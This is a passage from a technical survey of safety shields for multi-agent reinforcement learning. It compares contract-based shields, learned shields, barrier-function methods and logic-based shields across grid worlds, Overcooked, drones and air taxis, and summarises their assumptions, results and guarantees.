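where N꜀ is the number of blocks in which the agents used the contract, N is the total number of blocks, and β sets how strongly the algorithm favours contracts it has tried less often. Older blocks count for less, because the agents improve as they learn and an early result may say little about what a contract would earn now. With the settings in the experiments, a block loses half its weight after about 14 further blocks.

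The agents stay safe whichever contract the bandit picks, because every contract in the library has passed the tests. The agents have to communicate briefly between blocks to agree on the next contract, but they don't need to communicate while they act.

The bandit chooses contracts by reward, regardless of how many actions they allow. Adalat and colleagues note that a stricter contract can make coordination easier to learn. This may also be why the agents in Melcer and colleagues' momentum task earned more with the less permissive shields.

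Adalat and colleagues prove that if the library includes a contract that allows the best safe policy, the best policy available under the library is as good as the best safe policy overall. They do not prove that the bandit will settle on the right contract or that the agents will learn the policy.

They tested the method in six environments and compared 15 algorithmic variants. Eight had no shield, five had ordinary shields and two used contracts. In three environments, no ordinary set of separate shields could enforce the chosen safety rule.

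| Environment | Contracts considered | Contracts certified | Ordinary separate shields possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line of cars | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
| Grid routing | 4,097 | 81 | No |
| Trains | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Lifting loads | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
| Pressure Plate | 2 | 1 | No |
| Warehouse | 1,369 | 16 | No |

Where ordinary separate shields were possible, agents with contracts earned more reward than agents with those shields, and almost as much as a shielded learner that controls all agents centrally. Each variant had three training runs of a million steps per environment, so small differences in reward mean little. Choosing between contracts added almost no training time, not counting the time needed to build the library.

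In Pressure Plate, only one contract passed certification, so the bandit had no choice to make. In the warehouse, none of the certified contracts required anything beyond the safety rule. The program apparently made separate shields possible there by checking the robots' masks together, without any extra promises.

The search also depends on the designer, because the program builds promises from a vocabulary that the designer supplies for each environment. For the trains, the vocabulary includes the statement "train 1 yields to train 2", and for grid routing it includes "agent 1 keeps agent 2's reserved route clear". Somebody who can write these statements already has a good idea of what the agents need to promise each other. The program then finds combinations that work and proves that they are safe.

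Adalat and colleagues limited formulas to a depth of two to keep the number of candidates manageable. This depth allows "always" in front of a simple statement but few more complicated promises. If the best policy needs a promise such as "hold the door until the runner has passed, then move to the next plate", the library probably won't contain it.

The method also needs a finite model of the whole group that is exact in every respect that affects safety, and adding the status of each promise makes this model larger. The tests had two or three learning agents. The test with a line of cars had two controlled cars, gaps of up to 20 units and speeds from 0 to 2, while Brorholt and colleagues handled nine controlled cars with gaps of up to 200 metres and speeds from −10 to 20 metres a second. Their method scales better because it never builds the joint model, but it can avoid building one only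 when the promises fit into an order.

### What the promises replace

All of these methods start from a known safety specification and a known abstraction. The promises make up only for not knowing what the other agents will learn to do. In the narrow passage, a shield on robot B can enforce the assumption that B never drives into an occupied cell, whatever B learns. But promises do not protect against harms that the specification omits, such as the overloaded bridge described earlier.

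Getting the abstraction right is hard even in a grid world. Melcer and colleagues wrote several versions of theirs, each with "subtle but serious bugs", before they had accurate models. In later work, they assume that the user supplies a correct abstraction and specification, and recommend redundant safety systems in case either is wrong. *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments* (2025) likewise claims to prevent all violations only where a model is available. Melcer and colleagues have since tried to learn a shield without a model or a specification, which the next section examines.

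Promises bind only shielded agents. Melcer and colleagues state this assumption for their 2024 method, and it applies to the other methods too. Relying on promises can make an agent more vulnerable to unshielded agents. In the pair example, the strictest mask keeps agent 1 at action 0, which is safe whatever agent 2 does. If agent 2 promises to play 0, agent 1 may also choose action 1. But if an unshielded agent that plays 1 half the time then replaces agent 2, action 1 is no longer safe for agent 1.

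The shields must also come from the same calculation. The splitting algorithm can give the right of way to either agent. Suppose two companies each run it correctly on the same model, but one tries agent 1 first and the other tries agent 2 first. If each company installs only its own robot's shield, both robots have the right of way, and both may choose action 1.

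## Multi-agent shields with learned or partial safety knowledge

All the multi-agent shields described so far start from a written safety specification, and nearly all of them need a model of the environment. In *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Melcer and colleagues use neither. Their agents learn individual shields from records of what the group did and whether it broke the safety rule. Yang and Yoshida describe the method as an option when a model or specification is unavailable or would take too much work to write.

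### One score for each agent and action

Each agent i has a safety function Fᵢ(s, aᵢ), a neural network that scores each of the agent's actions in state s between 0 and 1. The agent's shield allows every action that scores above 0.5. The Cartesian condition requires every combination of allowed actions to be safe, and every agent must also have at least one allowed action.

The records do not show which individual actions were at fault. If two robots collide, the record contains the state, both actions and the fact that a violation occurred, but not which robot should have acted differently. Melcer and colleagues therefore combine the individual scores into a joint score:

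F(s, a) = max(D(s, a), minᵢ Fᵢ(s, aᵢ))

D is another network, which scores whole joint actions. Training moves F towards 1 for joint actions that were safe and towards 0.01 for those that were not. (A target of exactly 0 can cause numerical errors.)

Suppose a joint action is unsafe and F has correctly learned to score it 0.01. F is the larger of two numbers, so both are at most 0.01. At least one agent's individual score is therefore 0.01 or less, and that agent's shield blocks its part of the joint action. Any value of F up to 0.5 has the same effect, so the score does not have to be exact.

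In the example where only (1, 1) is unsafe, the following scores fit all the targets:

| Joint action | F₁ | F₂ | Lower of the two | D | F | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Agent 1 may choose either action, but agent 2 may choose only 0. The reverse assignment fits equally well, so which agent has priority may depend on chance.

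D is needed because of (0, 1), which is safe although agent 2's shield blocks it. Without D, agent 2's score y for action 1 would have to fit two targets, 1 for (0, 1) and 0.01 for (1, 1). If both joint actions are equally common in the records, the squared error (y − 1)² + (y − 0.01)² is smallest at y = 0.505. This value is just above the threshold, so both agents could choose action 1.

But D also allows shields that are stricter than necessary. If both agents score action 1 at 0.01, and D assigns 1 to (1, 0) and (0, 1), all the targets are met again, but the agents can play only (0, 0). Melcer and colleagues discourage the network from relying on D by adding a small penalty wherever D and the lowest individual score add up to more than 1. Here the sum is only 1.01, so the penalty is negligible and does not rule out the stricter shields.

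To make sure that each agent always has an allowed action, they divide its scores by the highest one:

Fᵢ(s, aᵢ) = g(s, aᵢ) / max g(s, a′), with the maximum taken over all of agent i's actions a′,

where g is a positive number that the network produces. If g is 3, 2.4 and 0.3 for three actions, their scores are 1, 0.8 and 0.1, and the shield allows the first two. The best action always scores 1.

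The agents need D only during training. Afterwards, each agent looks up its own scores without communicating. The number of scores grows only linearly with the number of agents.

### Learning the shield and the policy together

The agents learn their policies with MAPPO while the shield is still changing, so the convergence guarantee for a fixed shield does not apply.

Melcer and colleagues found that this could make training break down. MAPPO keeps raising the probability of an action that works well, and sometimes that action became about 10²⁰⁰ times as likely as the next most likely one. If the shield then blocked it, the agent had to choose an action whose probability had been almost zero, and the resulting update was large enough to cause numerical errors. The usual remedy is a bonus for policies that spread their probability over several actions. This doesn't fully solve the problem,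 because a policy can put nearly all its probability on two actions and the shield may later block both.

The solution limits the differences between the raw scores that the policy network gives to actions. An action's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. Training stops raising a score once it is more than 20 above the lowest, and stops lowering it once it is more than 20 below the highest. This limits the ratio between two actions' probabilities to roughly e²⁰, or about 485 million. Another term in the training objective pulls the scores of blocked actions towards that of the least likely allowed action.

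The shield's own data stays valid when the robots' policies change, because it records the outcomes of joint actions, not where each robot tends to go. If two robots collide when they enter the same cell, they do so whatever their policies are, so the shield can keep learning from old records.

### Tests in a grid world and a kitchen

Melcer and colleagues tested the method with two agents that had to avoid collisions. They ran ten trials of up to two million steps in each setting, and compared the learned shield with unshielded MAPPO and with MAPPO plus an extra penalty for unsafe actions.

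In the grid world, the agents started at random positions on the ISR map from earlier experiments and had to reach their goals within 500 steps. Each step carried a small penalty, and a collision carried a large one but ended the episode. The agents at first learned to collide immediately to avoid further step penalties. The learned shield soon blocked these collisions, and the shielded agents earned more reward than the unshielded ones, which had to discover the better strategy by chance.

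The other test used *Overcooked*, a game in which two cooks prepare onion soup in a cramped kitchen. One layout was two by three cells, and the other was three by three with a counter in the middle. The game had no penalty for collisions, and unshielded agents were still colliding late in training. With the extra penalty, agents failed to learn a useful policy. Shielded agents earned almost as much reward as unshielded ones. Melcer and colleagues suggest that the shield may have been slightly too cautious, which would fit the formula, since it tolerates strict shields.

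With the learned shield, unsafe actions per episode fell to zero in all three settings. The results appear only as smoothed curves, without totals, so it is unclear how many collisions the agents needed in order to learn. The same training settings worked in both domains, which is encouraging, but the tests covered only small grids, two agents and one type of violation.

The evidence for safety is also only experimental. The shields are correct only where F is correct, and nothing guarantees that F is correct for joint actions missing from the records. By contrast, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can state a confidence level for their single-agent shield, which also learns probabilities from data.

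### What the learner still needs to be told

Melcer and colleagues describe the method as using no human-provided information about the environment or its safety specification. This is true of written information, but something has to report whether each joint action broke the safety rule. That can be a line of code in a simulator, or it might be a bump sensor or a person in a warehouse. A person must still decide what counts as harm, and the shield will never learn to prevent a bridge from being overloaded if nothing reports the overload.

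The report of a violation can depend only on the current state and joint action. So the shield could learn the water tank's rule that each valve setting must last three seconds only if the state included the valve's recent history.

The method also assumes that a joint action in a given state is either always safe or always unsafe. If a joint action caused a crash 30% of the time, its average target would be 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70. This is above the threshold, so the shield could allow it.

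The agents have to break the rule to get examples of unsafe actions, as expected from the earlier argument that learning without violations requires outside knowledge. The method therefore suits simulators and settings where accidents do little harm.

Finally, the agents must cooperate and observe the full state. Melcer and colleagues doubt that simply giving the networks a memory would soundly handle partial observability, because the relationship between individual and joint safety would be more complex. They leave partial observability and groups with partly competing goals to future work.

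### Why deadlock states are the hard case

Melcer and colleagues also assume that there are no deadlock states, so every state has at least one safe joint action. This assumption generally holds for agents that can stop at once, but often fails for agents with momentum. The designer must know something about the dynamics to know that it holds.

The formula cannot represent a deadlock state, where the target is 0.01 for every joint action. If every agent takes its highest-scoring action, all the individual scores are 1, so F is at least 1 for that joint action.

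A larger difficulty is that the records don't identify the actions that make a violation unavoidable. The car that approaches the cliff too fast breaks no rule until it reaches the last free cell, where every action takes it over the edge. The records mark only the actions in this last state as unsafe, but the mistake came several steps earlier.

Melcer and colleagues suggest changing the targets so that actions leading to deadlock states also count as unsafe. A separate learned function would predict which states these are. For the car, this would first mark the step into the last cell as unsafe, then the step before it, and so on back to the mistake. This process resembles the backward search that finds the water tank's losing states, but it uses learned estimates instead of a known model, so an error about one state could spread to the states before it. With several agents, the function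 would also have to account for their joint actions. Melcer and colleagues suggest updating the agents one after another or adapting an existing method for combining their values, but have not yet tested either.

### Barrier functions for many agents

Other methods learn control barrier functions, which give each state a number that shows whether the system can stay safe. These methods can handle momentum and far more agents, but most need a model of how the agents move.

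*Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control (2023)* used a barrier function that each agent computes from the neighbours within its sensing range. Zhang, So and colleagues (2024) extended the idea in *GCBF+*. The designer supplies the equations of motion, a minimum distance and a simple controller that steers each agent to its goal but may cause collisions. Neural networks then learn the barrier function and a safer policy.

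The training program labels states by simulating the current policy from each one, for up to 32 steps if the agents have momentum. It labels a state safe if no collision follows and unsafe if the state already contains a collision. It leaves a state unlabeled if it leads to a later collision, because a better policy might have avoided it. The agents became less safe when the simulation covered only four steps. The equations of motion make this look-ahead possible, and the learned shields lack it.

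Zhang and colleagues prove that one such barrier function can keep any number of agents safe if it satisfies the barrier condition in every state and all the agents obey it. Their networks learn from sampled states, so the proof does not show that a particular trained network is safe.

They trained the networks with 8 agents and tested them with up to 1,024. In tests with 128 obstacles, more than 98% of the agents reached their goals without a collision. In a group of 1,024, up to 20 agents may therefore have collided or failed to arrive. In complex environments with nonlinear dynamics, the success rate was over 55%, compared with less than 10% for the 2023 version. In crowded spaces, fewer agents reached their goals, possibly because they blocked one another and the supplied controller could not resolve this.

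Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Safe Optimal Control*, do without the equations of motion and the supplied controller. Their method, DGPPO, still needs an "avoid function", which measures danger and is positive in unsafe states. For a given policy, the method learns

V(x) = the highest value that the avoid function will reach from state x onwards.

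If V is zero or less at state x, the policy never enters an unsafe state from there. V cannot rise while the agents follow the same policy, because it already accounts for any danger on the remaining path. V therefore serves as a barrier function (with the signs reversed, so that low values are safe), and the agents can learn it from experience. A similar function might help learned shields handle deadlock states.

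In tests with three, five and seven agents, DGPPO had a safety rate close to 100%. In one task, safety fell by about 15% when Zhang and colleagues used the avoid function itself as the barrier. They acknowledge that the guarantee requires the barrier condition to hold in every state, which is hard to achieve by learning. They leave random dynamics to future work. DGPPO trains the agents to satisfy the condition but does not block an action that violates it, so it is not strictly a shield.

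Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, train an ordinary MAPPO policy and then freeze it. A second network learns to correct the policy's actions by imitating an optimisation program that applies a standard barrier condition. The designer therefore has to supply that condition as well as the safe distances.

The paper claims to guarantee zero violations but reports a violation rate of 3.3%, compared with 31.2% for MAPPO alone and 2.3% for a method based on constrained optimisation. The definition of this rate is unclear, because the paper equates it with one minus the share of targets reached, which does not match the reported figures. The agents reached 82.9% of their targets, compared with 84.8% for MAPPO and 72.7% for the constrained method. The correction looks like a good compromise between safety and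 performance, but not a strict guarantee, and it offers no protection while the first policy is learning.

### When safe pairs are not enough

A group of agents can be in danger even if every pair in it could stay safe, as with the drone that has a neighbour on each side. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an air taxi could avoid either of two others but not both. Control engineers call such a state a "leaky corner".

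Choi and colleagues start from known equations of motion and a required distance between agents. From these, a program computes an exact barrier function for two agents, which took less than an hour for the air taxis. During operation, each agent identifies the neighbour it most urgently needs to avoid, and a filter corrects its action to prevent a collision. If two agents select each other, each separately solves the same optimisation problem and carries out its own part of the solution.

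The filter deals with only one neighbour at a time, so the learned policy has to prevent situations that involve more than one. During training, an agent receives a penalty when more than one other agent is within its "conflict range" and getting closer. Outside this range, an agent can avoid another agent even if that agent tries to hit it. For drones that had to stay 0.5 metres apart, the range was 1 metre.

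Choi and colleagues prove that if an agent has at most one neighbour inside the range, and each pair is safe on its own, the agent and its neighbours can avoid collisions involving that agent. But two of those neighbours may still interfere with each other, so the guarantee covers only pairs. The filter is also off for the first half of training, so that the agents can explore more freely in the simulator.

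In one test, policies trained with four simulated drones controlled eight. The layered method had no near-collisions in 25 episodes. DGPPO, which did not have a model of the drones' motion, had done well with four drones, but with eight, near-collisions made up 9.1% of its recorded data. The rate for a hand-designed barrier method was 8.8%.

Air taxis are harder to keep apart because they cannot stop in the air. The table compares the full method with a policy trained without the filter or the penalty:

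| Simulation | Near-collisions, full method | Near-collisions, simpler policy | Travel time, full method | Travel time, simpler policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 air taxis merging | 0.021% | 0.055% | 451 s | 676 s |
| 16 air taxis crossing | 0.056% | 0.058% | 661 s | 987 s |

With 16 vehicles, the full method cut travel time by a third but was hardly any safer. Choi and colleagues also flew three real drones through two shared waypoints. The drones finished in 13 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for a policy trained without the filter.

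### Rules written as logic

A designer who knows some safety rules but has no complete model can write those rules as a logic program. Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use ProbLog, a language for rules with probabilities. From the rules and the agent's sensor readings, the program calculates P(safe | s, a), the probability that action a is safe in state s. The shield then changes the agent's policy π to

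π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / Σ π(b | s) · P(safe | s, b), summed over all actions b.

This makes risky actions less likely but blocks only those with a safety probability of zero. Suppose each agent in the pair example chooses action 1 half the time, and the rules assign a safety probability of 1 to action 0 and 0.5 to action 1. The shields lower each agent's probability of choosing action 1 from 1/2 to 1/3. The probability of the unsafe joint action (1, 1) falls from 1/4 to 1/9, but over ten steps the agents would still have about a 69% chance of choosing it at least once.

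Chatterji and Acar prove that each agent's expected safety, according to its own rules, is never lower with the shield than without it. They point out that this does not guarantee safety at every step.

The tests used games with two to five agents, where "safe" mostly meant following a rule about cooperation. In the stag hunt, two players earn 4 points each if they hunt a stag together, while a player who hunts a hare earns 2. Unshielded agents settled on hares. With a shield that forbade hares, they always hunted the stag and earned 4. But this rule specifies exactly what the agents should do, so the designer had already solved the problem for them.

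In a grid version of the game, two agents with a strict shield earned 393 points per episode in evaluation, compared with 16 without a shield. Their average safety was 0.95 by the shield's own measure, but the penalties for hunting a stag alone rose from 5.5 to 11.1 per episode. If hunting alone counts as dangerous, the shield made the agents less safe.

Chatterji and Acar shielded only some of the agents in groups of five. The group cooperated more as the number of shielded agents grew. The effect was stronger when all the agents shared the same network parameters, because training the shielded agents also changed the others' policies. Parameter sharing does not help with a robot from another company, whose training the designer cannot influence. Chatterji and Acar also acknowledge that rules become difficult to write by hand for complex, changing environments.

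| Method | Supplied | Learned | Agents tested | Violations | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned shields | A report of each violation, full observation and no deadlock states | Shields and policies | 2 | Zero per episode by the end, but some during training | None, unless the joint score is correct |
| GCBF+ | Equations of motion, minimum distance and a controller | Barrier function and policy | Up to 1,024 | Under 2% of agents collided or missed their goals in the obstacle tests | Safe if the barrier condition holds in every state |
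| DGPPO | Avoid function | Barrier function and policy | 3, 5 and 7 | Close to zero | Safe if the barrier condition holds in every state |
| MAPPO with learned corrections | Safe distances and a barrier condition to imitate | Policy, then corrections | Not stated | 3.3% | Claimed, but not supported by the results |
| Layered filters | Equations of motion and minimum distance | Policy | Up to 16 simulated and 3 real | None for eight drones, up to 0.056% for air taxis | For pairs only |
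| Probabilistic logic shields | Logical rules and safety-related sensor readings | Policy | 2 to 5 | Average safety of 0.95 in the two-agent grid game | Expected safety no lower than without the shield |
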